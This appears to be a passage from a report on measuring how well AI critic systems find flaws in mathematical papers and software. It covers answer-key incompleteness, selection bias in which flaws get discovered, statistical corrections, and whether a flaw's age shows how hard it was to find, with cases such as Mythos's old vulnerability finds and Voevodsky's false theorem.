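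She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published statistics papers, using the versions from before the authors' corrections. One paper concerned e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis in the way that winnings measure success in betting. If the hypothesis is true, the average e-value should be at most 1. The paper claimed that this holds whenever the analyst chooses to stop collecting data. KAPPA constructed a case based on a fair coin, in which the analyst stops at time 3 or time 4 depending on how it lands. The e-value is 3/2 in one case and 1 in the other, so its average is

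½ × (3/2 + 1) = 5/4.

This exceeds 1 and refutes the claim, as the authors' own correction had done with a different example.

| Paper's subject | Results with a recorded problem | Covered by the authors' correction | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values for comparing forecasts | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Combinations of heavy-tailed variables | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | 2 | 2 | 0 |
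| Total | 13 | 4 | 9 |

KAPPA found every published error at the step that the correction named. She and Wang also checked the nine other problems it reported by hand and judged them all to be real. Most are missing conditions at the edge of a definition, but two are theorems that are false as stated. KAPPA's precision would be 4/13, or 31%, under SPOT's rule, but it was 100% according to the hand check.

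Three papers are a very small sample, and She and Wang chose them partly because Lean's library could express most of the mathematics. In the third paper, they examined only the results around the known error. The checks also took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65 per paper, compared with 50 cents or less for Bianchi and colleagues' checker.

A computer can confirm that a Lean statement is false, but not that it means the same as the sentence in the paper. In one case, an agent drafted a translation in which a step was false only because of how the agent had defined the problem. A reviewing agent caught the mistake. Otherwise, KAPPA might have recorded a counterexample to something the paper never claimed. A person still has to compare the statements, although that is usually much quicker than checking a proof.

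Lean could also help with the missing control group. A published proof that has passed a Lean check with no unproved assumptions is a much better example of sound work than a paper in which nobody has yet found a mistake.

### Running the code and waiting

In software, a working demonstration of the kind BountyBench requires can confirm a flag even if the flaw has no CVE. Revelio found a flaw in OpenEXR that was unlisted until the maintainers confirmed it. The same method could settle some of the HoF-Bench findings that currently have no verdict.

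A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence that a flag is false than a successful one is that it's true. The flaw may need an unusual configuration, or the critic may be better at noticing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Proof checks can also be inconclusive. Some of KAPPA's ended unfinished because Lean's library lacked the necessary theory, and She and Wang don't count such results against the paper being checked.

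Testers can also store a critic's flags and score them again years later, when people have confirmed more flaws. In the paper on heavy-tailed variables, for example, KAPPA flagged eight results. The authors' correction covers one of them, and the journal version adds missing conditions to two others. If a tester first scored the flags against the corrections alone and later added the journal version, KAPPA's measured precision would rise from 4/13 to 6/13 (31% to 46%).

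To make this possible, testers have to keep each flag's full text and location, the critic's version, and the date. They also need to record which flags they sent to the authors. An author who receives an objection may correct an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so flags that authors have seen will tend to be confirmed more often than equally good flags they haven't seen.

Rescoring can confirm a flag that previously matched no known flaw, but a flag may still be right however long it stays unmatched. Castillo-Ramirez observed that mathematicians rarely correct their published work in public, and the other problems that KAPPA found in the paper on heavy-tailed variables are still in the journal version.

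## Which flaws get discovered, and how that skews the score

An incomplete answer key lowers a critic's measured precision. It can also distort recall if the flaws people discover are easier to spot than the ones they never find.

Suppose a body of work contains 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, and people eventually discover 60% of the easy flaws but only 5% of the hard ones. A test set built from these discoveries would contain 300 easy flaws and 25 hard ones. The table shows the results for a critic that finds 80% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones.

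| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the work | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flaws the critic would find in the work | 400 | 50 | 450 (45%) |
| Flaws in the test set | 300 | 25 | 325 |
| Flaws the critic finds in the test set | 240 | 2.5 | 242.5 (75%) |

The critic scores about 75% on the test set, although it catches 45% of all the flaws. Every item in the test set is a real flaw, and collecting ten times as many in the same way would still give about 75%.

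A skewed test set doesn't always give a wrong score. If the critic found 45% of the easy flaws and 45% of the hard ones, it would score 45% on any mix. In general, let d be a flaw's chance of discovery and r the critic's chance of finding it. The expected gap between the test score and the true recall is

Cov(d, r) / d̄,

where d̄ is the average of d. The covariance, Cov(d, r), is positive when the flaws that people tend to discover are also the ones the critic tends to find. In the example, the gap is 0.096/0.325, or about 30 percentage points. A critic that was best at finding what people overlook would have a negative covariance, and its score would be too low.

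### How a flaw reaches a test set

A flaw enters a test set only if someone looks at the work, notices the flaw and reports it, others believe the report, someone records it, and the test builder keeps it. Small disadvantages at these six stages compound. If easy flaws have an 80% chance of passing each stage and hard flaws have a 60% chance, about 26% of the easy flaws (0.8⁶) reach the test set, but only about 5% of the hard ones (0.6⁶) do.

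Readers look hardest at prominent work. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) draws on over 3,000 published letters in which scientists criticised particular papers. The criticised papers' average citation percentile within their journal was 67.7 in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, and 54.2 in *Physical Review Letters*. Papers picked at random would average 50. Journals also tend to retract papers faster when the papers get a lot of news or social media attention, according to *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025). Flaws in obscure papers therefore tend to be missing from a test built on confirmed flaws, whether they are easy or hard to find.

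In software, money also affects where people look. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Outside researchers, who earn bounties for their reports, did not get the model. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. A fall in outside reports about a program may therefore mean researchers have moved to other programs.

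People mostly notice flaws that make something go visibly wrong. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 65.7% arose from ordinary use of the software and only 5.6% from reading its source code. In papers, a wrong number can survive because few readers redo the calculation. *Correction notices in psychology* estimates that journals publish about one correction per 100 psychology articles. But it cites a study of 35 articles with open data, 24 of which had at least one value that independent analysts failed to reproduce. Many of those discrepancies may be trivial, so the comparison doesn't show how many serious errors remain hidden.

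Readers who notice an error often don't report it. *Keep calm and carry on* cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications but only 13% had reported them. The figures don't show which errors went unreported. Underreporting would shift the test set towards serious flaws if the unreported errors were mostly minor, or towards simple flaws if they were mostly hard to explain.

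People who report a flaw then have to convince others, such as the publisher, that it is real. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* followed almost 900 papers that investigators had flagged as problematic. Publishers reached a decision on fewer than a third, over a median of more than three years. Public pressure may help, since *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* found that a correction or retraction was about seven times as likely when people had discussed a paper's data problems online.

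Software bugs are easier to confirm when someone has demonstrated them. In Liu and colleagues' data, the odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were more than twice as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce it. Of the bugs that AI had discovered, often by reading code, 62% had no clear verdict, compared with roughly 43% of all reports. Most of the AI discoveries were recent, which explains some of the difference, but subtle faults that nobody has seen cause a failure are also harder to confirm.

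Even an accepted flaw may never enter a public record. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. ACM, a professional society for computing, had retracted 354 works, 98.3% of them over a single incident. None of the 354 retractions cited plagiarism or concerns about data. Some ACM papers very likely had such problems, but a test set built from retractions would include no examples from ACM.

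Retraction rates also vary by field. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.49 retractions per 10,000 articles in physics and 33.97 in electrical engineering and computer science. The paper links the recent surge in retractions mainly to organised fraud, such as fake peer review and businesses that sell fabricated papers, so the difference doesn't mean that computing papers contain ten times as many mistakes as physics papers.

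CVE records depend on policy too. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) notes that some software vendors don't register their flaws and others register mainly the severe ones. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 bug bounty reports that never led to a CVE. In 20%, someone said a fix was already in place, and in 10%, that the threat was small. In 13%, someone had asked for a CVE and got no reply, while 70% gave no reason. Some reports fit more than one category. If many of these omissions are haphazard, they shrink a test set but don't make it easier.

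Finally, the test builder filters out some of the discovered flaws. SPOT, for example, excludes flaws that a reader can't see in the paper itself. A date filter may also remove serious flaws, because journals take longer to correct them. In *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, corrections took an average of 468 days for severe mistakes and 186 days for mild ones, according to *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*. SPOT accepts only papers from 2024 onwards, and its makers tested models on it in spring 2025. A severe mistake that took the average time to correct could therefore qualify only if its paper appeared in the first weeks of 2024.

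### Flaws found by AI

AISLE's AI analyser discovered all 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, so the benchmark leaves out any flaw that current AI can't find. A critic's score therefore overestimates its recall over all the flaws in those programs. Simecek and colleagues also required at least five AISLE discoveries per repository, which excluded projects where the analyser had found few flaws. They suggest comparing the benchmark with a census of CVEs credited to many different AI systems. This could show whether AISLE's discoveries are typical of AI discoveries, but not how they differ from the flaws that every AI system misses.

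A flaw that one AI system found isn't necessarily easy for another. With briefings, all ten of HoF-Bench's small models found 21 of the flaws, but none found 11 others. The flaws left in heavily reviewed programs such as OpenSSL may also be harder to find than a typical CVE that a person found. A critic's HoF-Bench score could therefore be higher or lower than its score on human discoveries, even if it overstates how well the critic finds flaws in general.

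Test sets based on new CVEs will increasingly have the same bias. Mosk found that firms with access to the AI model Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which could not get it. According to Mosk, AI finds memory errors more easily than flaws such as missing permission checks, because an automatic test can confirm a memory error with almost no effort. This advantage depends on running the program, but HoF-Bench's critics only read code, and they did worst on C programs, where memory errors are concentrated.

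A tester could report scores separately for CVEs that people found and CVEs that AI found, but the official record lists a finder for fewer than half of all CVEs. Mosk identified at least one finder for 73% by adding vendors' advisories and other sources.

### Errors that authors admit

SPOT only includes errors that authors have acknowledged, which introduces a different bias. Someone who invented data has little reason to admit it, so the test set is skewed towards honest mistakes. Yet misconduct accounts for most retractions in some fields. *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributes 75.3% of 381 retractions to misconduct and 14.9% to data errors without misconduct.

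Even a retraction for "error" is often not a voluntary admission. In *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?*, Ribeiro, Mena-Chalco and colleagues (2023) examined 2,906 research articles that a public database listed as retracted for error. They could confirm only 464 cases (16%) in which the authors had requested the retraction and an honest mistake was the sole cause. They excluded unclear cases, so the true share may be higher.

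The direction of the bias depends on the critic. A critic that only reads the paper can see a wrong equation but may find no trace of competently invented data, so its score on admitted errors is probably too high as an estimate of its recall over all seriously flawed papers. A critic that specialises in signs of fraud, such as images copied from other papers, probably scores too low because the set contains few of the flaws it is good at finding.

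### Reweighting by type of flaw

A tester who knows how common each type of flaw really is can correct for the mix in the test set. If wₜ is the share of all real flaws that belong to type t, and rₜ is the critic's recall on that type, the corrected recall is

Σ wₜ rₜ.

In the opening example, half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, so the corrected recall is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%, which equals the true recall.

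The correction works there because all the hard flaws are equally hard. With a broad type such as "errors in proofs", people will probably discover the easier flaws first, and the corrected score will still be too high. Small groups also make the result uncertain. The example's test set has only 25 hard flaws. If the critic found three of them, its true recall on hard flaws could plausibly be from 4% to 30%, and its corrected recall from about 42% to 55%.

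Finding the right weights is the main difficulty. Mosk classifies 17.3% of recent CVEs as memory errors, but that is their share of disclosed flaws, not of all flaws in existing software. The causes of retractions also vary from study to study. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* cites a study of retractions from 1982 to 2002 that attributed 61.8% to unintentional errors, and several other studies that attribute about two thirds or more to misconduct.

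Litvak suggests estimating the weights with planted errors, on the assumption that a critic catches the same share of each type of error in real papers as it does among planted ones. Suppose a critic catches 80% of planted calculation errors and 10% of planted omissions, and finds 40 calculation errors and 5 omissions in real papers. The estimated totals are then 40/0.8 = 50 calculation errors and 5/0.1 = 50 omissions.

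The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and that someone has confirmed the 45 flags. Litvak acknowledges that it also fails for any type of error that no system catches, because the formula would then divide zero by zero.

### Auditing a sample in depth

Another solution is to choose works at random and examine each with equal care, whether or not anyone has complained about it. This removes the effects of fame, silence and publishers' policies, but the auditors can still overlook flaws that are hard to find.

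In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) audited an entire small field instead of a random sample. They had planned to review animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after bleeding around the brain, but became suspicious because hundreds of compounds had supposedly worked in animals and none had proved effective in patients. They first checked a random sample of 80 articles by eye, then examined all 608 with Imagetwin, a program that compares figures with one another and with about 75 million scientific images.

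Aquarius and colleagues judged 243 articles (40%) to be problematic, nearly all because of duplicated or manipulated images. Only 12 of the 243 had received a correction or retraction unrelated to the audit, so a test set built only from those notices would have included 5% of the problematic articles. By July 2025, after the team had reported its findings, journals had corrected or retracted 74 of the 243, less than a third.

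The audit also found that in 133 of the articles, part of an image appeared in a different article. A critic that saw only one paper at a time would miss this overlap. But Aquarius and colleagues were looking for image problems, so the audit is little evidence of how common faulty statistics or invented measurements were.

Auditors have to check many papers when flaws are rare. If 40% of papers have a flaw of the relevant kind, auditors need to check about 250 to find 100 flawed ones, but if only 1% do, they need to check about 10,000. They can check fewer papers by estimating how common each type of flaw is from a small random audit, then using those estimates to reweight scores from a larger set of known flaws.

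### Estimating the total from two searches

Two overlapping searches can give an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first search finds 50 flaws and the second finds 80, including 40 of the first search's 50. This suggests that the second search's recall is 80%. If its 80 flaws are 80% of the total, the total is 100. Together, the searches have found 50 + 80 − 40 = 90 different flaws, so about ten remain.

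This reasoning fails if the flaws that the first search found were also easier for the second. In the opening example with 1,000 flaws, suppose two teams work separately, and each finds 60% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each team finds 325 flaws, and they share 181.25 on average. The estimate is

325 × 325 / 181.25 ≈ 583,

which misses over 400 flaws. Making separate estimates for easy and hard flaws would fix this in principle. But the teams would share only one or two hard flaws, so the estimate for those would depend mostly on luck.

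Using the same model for both searches can be even worse. In Litvak's test, repeat runs found no new errors, so two runs of the best model would both find the same 71 errors and give an estimate of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, although 100 were planted. Using two different systems would be better.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in proofs and the other in statistics, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they add to n₁ and n₂ but rarely to m. Someone therefore has to confirm the flags before using the formula.

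### When a skewed set still ranks critics fairly

A tester who only wants to know which critic is better may not need these corrections. If one critic has higher recall on every type of flaw at every level of difficulty, it will score highest whatever the mix of flaws, apart from chance.

The ranking can be wrong when critics have different strengths. Suppose a second critic in the opening example finds 40% of the easy flaws and 60% of the hard ones. Its recall over all 1,000 flaws is 50%, better than the first critic's 45%. But it finds only 135 of the 325 flaws in the test set, so it scores 42%, far below the first critic's 75%.

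Something similar could have happened with SPOT, where o3 was better at finding errors in equations and proofs and GPT-4.1 was better at finding duplicated figures. On a test of only these two error types, GPT-4.1's score over four runs would overtake o3's once duplicated figures made up somewhere between 56% and 59% of the items. They make up only 42% of these errors in SPOT because Son and colleagues removed many of them. With the original mix, GPT-4.1 might have scored higher than o3.

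HoF-Bench provides some evidence that critics can differ mainly in overall strength. Simecek and colleagues modelled the chance p that critic i finds flaw j in a single run as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + θᵢ − δⱼ,

where θᵢ is the critic's strength, δⱼ is the flaw's difficulty, and α sets the average level. If this model is right, a stronger critic has a better chance of finding every flaw, so no selection of flaws can reverse the expected ranking. Simecek and colleagues also tried a version in which some flaws separate strong critics from weak ones more sharply than others do, but it did not fit better.

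HoF-Bench did not test whether critics have several distinct skills, because four runs per flaw gave too little data. An earlier AISLE study of 50 models and 50 CVEs used three separate factors. HoF-Bench's ten critics also worked in the same software with the same instructions, so they probably differed less in their strengths than critics with different tools would.

Testers can look for reversals by reporting recall separately for each type of flaw. Checking for reversals by difficulty is harder, because an answer key records what each flaw was but not how hard it was to find.

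## Whether a long delay shows that a flaw was hard to find

A tester who can't measure how hard a flaw was to find can often work out how long it went unnoticed, so the delay looks like a useful stand-in for difficulty. The best argument for testing critics on later-confirmed flaws depends on delay being a good measure of difficulty. If experts worked with a proof or a program for twenty years without seeing an error, the error was beyond the checking of that time. A critic that finds it from the original text, with no hint and no memory of the answer, has done something those experts did not. That would be a reason to trust the critic on new work that today's experts can't fully check.

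A flaw that nobody found for a long time was not necessarily hard to find. Experts may have missed it because it was hard to see, or because none of them looked.

### Two flaws with the same delay

The chance that someone discovers a flaw in a given year depends on how many capable people look at the work and how likely each of them is to notice the flaw. One hypothetical flaw is in an encryption library that 200 capable people examine every year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of noticing it. Another is in a paper that gets one capable reader every five years, who has a 1 in 2 chance of noticing it.

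| | Flaw in the library | Flaw in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Capable readers per year | 200 | 0.2 |
| Chance that each one notices | 0.05% | 50% |
| Expected discoveries per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average delay | 10 years | 10 years |
| Readings in ten years | 2,000 | 2 |

If both flaws come to light after ten years, a test set will record the same delay for each, even though the flaw in the paper is a thousand times easier to notice. A critic that finds the flaw in the library has succeeded where about 2,000 readings failed, whereas a competent referee might have found the one in the paper.

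The number of readers who missed a flaw is better evidence of its difficulty than the number of years it went unnoticed. If each reader independently has a chance p of noticing the flaw, the probability that N readers all miss it is (1 − p)^N. If 2,000 readers have missed it, any p above 0.15% would make that many misses less than 5% likely. By the same standard, p could still be as high as 78% after only two misses. But hardly anyone counts readings, and two experts with the same training may have the same blind spot, in which case the second reading adds little evidence.

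### How long vulnerabilities last

The best measurements of delay come from software, because a project's version history shows when each line changed. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. They measured the time from the commit that introduced each flaw to the commit that fixed it. When nobody had identified the first commit by hand, they estimated its date from the code's history. The mean was about four years and the median about three.

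A flaw that lasts ten years sounds exceptional, but luck alone would produce plenty of them. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is the pattern one would see if every flaw had the same small chance of discovery each day. The share still hidden after x days would then be

e^(−x/1,501),

where 1,501 days is the average lifetime. For ten years this gives 9%, or about one flaw in eleven, with no difference in difficulty at all.

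Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the flaws within a project seem equally hard to find and that people discover them in random order. Some types of flaw lasted longer than others across the whole dataset, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. The overall differences therefore probably arose because some types are more common in projects where all flaws last longer.

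If the order of discovery were random, a long delay would not be evidence that a flaw was hard to find. But the study covers only flaws that people had found, so it could easily miss a minority of much harder ones. Suppose a program contains 900 flaws that take four years to find on average and 100 that take a hundred years. After 20 years, people will have found about 894 of the easier flaws and 18 of the harder ones. The harder flaws make up only 2% of these discoveries, too few to change the exponential curve much, but they make up 22% of the flaws that took more than 15 years to find. So a long delay raises the odds that a flaw was hard to find, but even in this example, most of the flaws found that late are easier ones that went unnoticed by chance.

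Comparing delays between projects is riskier, because a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. The average vulnerability lasted two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and seven in OpenSSL. But lifetimes closely tracked the age of a project's code, so OpenSSL's flaws may be no harder to find than Chromium's. The estimates are also too rough to rank individual flaws by age. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked their method against 1,171 flaws with known origins, the errors had a standard deviation of about two and a half years, although they largely cancelled out in the averages.

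A flaw can also last for years because people start looking for it late. Four of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins were in the Linux kernel and had lasted more than 13 years. Two of these were in code for USB devices, and researchers found them with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs. One researcher fuzzed the same part of Linux in 2017 and reported a batch of flaws, then resumed in 2019 and reported another. The two USB flaws may have lasted so long mainly because nobody had tested that code in the right way. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search very old code much less than moderately old code, but they did not measure how much attention either received.

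### The old flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in heavily tested software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that people have already removed nearly all the trivial flaws from such software, so whatever remains must be hard to find.

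The FFmpeg flaw shows that a count of past checks can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. But the fault appears only when a video frame consists of tens of thousands of slices, and real video uses a handful. A test that never produces such a frame cannot expose the flaw, however often it runs. The flaw's age is also ambiguous, because a programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003 but it became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

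The OpenBSD flaw is a better example of one that was hard to find. It depends on a number counting as both below one limit and above a higher one, which can happen only because very large values wrap around in computer arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Because the team directed different runs to different files, the number of runs doesn't show how often Mythos would find the flaw when looking in the right place.

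A later experiment suggests that two old flaws Mythos found differ greatly in how hard they are to spot. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort (2026) gave eight small models the relevant code for the OpenBSD flaw and for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Each of the eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw in a single answer. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another model labeled that code secure. The FreeBSD flaw may well have lasted 17 years because few people had looked closely at the function that contained it.

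Fort's company, AISLE, has its own AI analyser, so it has an interest in showing that Mythos isn't essential. The experiment also helped the models a lot by giving them the right function and, for FreeBSD, a note about which data came from the network. Some of the models were too ready to report a vulnerability. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only GPT-OSS-120b accepted it every time. But most of the models had correctly calculated how much room was left in the part of memory that overflowed, so they had probably understood the original flaw.

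Locating the right code may have been the hard part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even leading models, given no hints, missed the flaws Mythos had found. But AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that models as small as the ones Fort used detected the FreeBSD flaw even without hand-picked extracts. AISLE's software works systematically through an entire codebase, which might explain the difference.

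Other evidence suggests that some old flaws went unnoticed mainly for lack of attention. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how GLM 5.1, a model with freely available weights, found an 18-year-old flaw while running in an automated system. The author used a stronger model only afterwards, to work out how serious the flaw was.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Anthropic had by then offered up to $100 million in credits to search for such flaws, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found the same ones if someone had spent as much on looking. In curl, which several AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla judged Mythos to be as good as elite security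 researchers, so the curl result may not be typical.

### Fifteen years from objection to acceptance

In mathematics, a flaw can stay unconfirmed for years after someone has found it. Vladimir Voevodsky gives an example from his own work in the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter (2014). In 1989, he and Michael Kapranov published a theorem connecting ∞-groupoids, a kind of algebraic structure, with homotopy types, which classify shapes that one can continuously deform into each other. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until autumn 2013.

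Voevodsky gives two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had constructed a counterexample but could not show where the proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. Second, mathematicians trust one another based on reputation, and by 1998 Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Other researchers avoided using the theorem, but nobody pressed the two men about it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

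Simpson raised his objection after nine years, and it took another fifteen to convince Voevodsky. A test builder who dated the confirmation to Voevodsky's change of mind would record a discovery delay of 24 years, but the last fifteen are no evidence that the flaw was hard to find. The case also shows that a counterexample has limited value as confirmation until people establish that it is right.

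If a critic had come up with Simpson's argument in 2005, it would have counted as a false alarm under SPOT's rules, because the authors had not acknowledged an error and the argument did not locate one. The important date for contamination, though, is 1998, since a model trained on text from any later year could have learned about the objection.

Another of Voevodsky's errors shows that many readers may do very little checking. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. In his view, people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. There may have been very few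 real attempts to find the flaw during those six years of seminars.

A short delay can also mislead, because a flaw that one expert finds quickly can still be extremely hard to repair. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an important paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The replacement proof became public only in 1993, and it needed thirty pages of complex argument where the original had one paragraph.

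### Finding a flaw and verifying it

Even a test set made up entirely of hard-to-find flaws would have a more basic limitation. People eventually verified every flaw in the answer key, with or without a machine's help, so the set can't include flaws that people still can't verify. But critics would matter most for work so advanced that people can't tell a correct objection from a plausible mistake.

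A longer discovery delay doesn't bring a test closer to a situation where people struggle to judge a critic, because finding a flaw and verifying it are different tasks. The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years, but after Mythos had described it, anyone could confirm it by making the system crash. Simpson's case is more relevant to that situation. The flaw he pointed out had gone unnoticed for a much shorter time, but his objection was public for fifteen years before Voevodsky accepted it.

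Test builders could look for similar cases by recording when someone first described each flaw publicly and when experts accepted that it was real. A long gap would not always mean that the flaw was hard to verify, because reputation can also prolong a dispute.

### Extrapolating from known flaws

Testers can extrapolate a critic's recall to harder flaws, but the test set can't show whether the same trend holds for flaws that nobody can verify. Suppose recall is 80% on flaws that survived 10 expert readings, 70% on flaws that survived 100, and 60% on flaws that survived 1,000. Extrapolating gives 50% at 10,000, which is a reasonable guess for flaws of the same kind. Flaws that nobody can verify differ in more than the number of readings they have survived, so the trend might continue for them or break down completely.

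HoF-Bench comes fairly close to measuring how recall varies with scrutiny. When given briefings, all ten small models found 18 of the 50 flaws in JavaScript and PHP applications, but only 3 of the 45 in C projects such as OpenSSL. These results from Simecek and colleagues fit the idea that recall falls with scrutiny, but C may also be harder for these models to analyse.

*K2-Horizon* doesn't break down MathErrataBench's results by delay, but it does give the number of models that found each issue, which is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on delay. All eleven models found 32 of the issues. Since arXiv dates every version of a paper, a tester could check whether the issues that few models found also took the authors longer to correct. If there were no relationship, delay would be a poor guide to what models find difficult. None of the studies discussed so far has made this comparison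 or fitted a trend of recall against delay.

### Letting machines verify the flaws

Another reply is that people don't have to verify the flaws themselves. Carlini and colleagues mention that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that every one was real. They credit this to sanitizers, which detect memory errors as a program runs. A sanitizer can show that a program has failed without anyone following the critic's reasoning, and in mathematics a Lean proof can likewise show that a theorem is false. Testers could therefore score critics on flaws that no person would have managed to verify by reading.

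This extends the method, but only to flaws that a machine can check. The K2 Team points out that formal checks miss cases where a paper's text exaggerates its results. People also have to decide whether a flaw matters. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of cases, which is reassuring, but a crash alone could not have confirmed those ratings.

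Confirmation also takes time even when a machine can reproduce the fault. In April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, so Anthropic could not describe the rest. Instead, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings and promised to release the documents later. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a document but lets anyone check later that it has not changed. Testers could do the same to prove that a critic flagged a flaw before anyone confirmed it.

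### Assessors with older knowledge

The most direct reply is to test whether people can use a critic that knows more than they do. A tester would show a present-day critic's objections to assessors whose knowledge stops at an earlier date and see which ones they accept. The tester knows from later discoveries which objections are right, but the assessors must judge without that knowledge. For the 1989 theorem, the assessors could be mathematicians who know the field as it stood in 1998 and have never heard of the dispute. They would receive Simpson's objection mixed with false ones that look equally technical.

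The false objections are essential, because assessors who accept everything would also accept every correct objection. Suppose half of a critic's objections are correct, and the assessors accept 70% of the correct ones and 50% of the false ones. Of the objections they accept,

35 / (35 + 25) ≈ 58%

are correct, compared with 50% before they made any judgements. The critic may have found important flaws, but these assessors can barely separate them from its mistakes.

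Voevodsky and Kapranov were in a similar position in 1998 and rejected a correct objection. They were hardly neutral, though, and one case can't show how often other experts would make the same mistake. None of the studies discussed so far reports a deliberate test of this kind.

One reason may be that suitable assessors are hard to find. People can't unlearn what they know, and specialists tend to hear about the famous mistakes in their field. Models with early knowledge cutoffs could take their place, but older models are usually also less capable. If such a model rejected a correct objection, the tester could supply the later result and ask again. A changed verdict would suggest that the model had lacked knowledge, and an unchanged one that it couldn't follow the argument.

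A future critic might rely on ideas that no person has worked out, and success with the old disputes would be only weak evidence that people could judge such ideas. In those disputes, the critic's advantage would come largely from later human research, which assessors with the knowledge of 1998 could learn if someone taught them.
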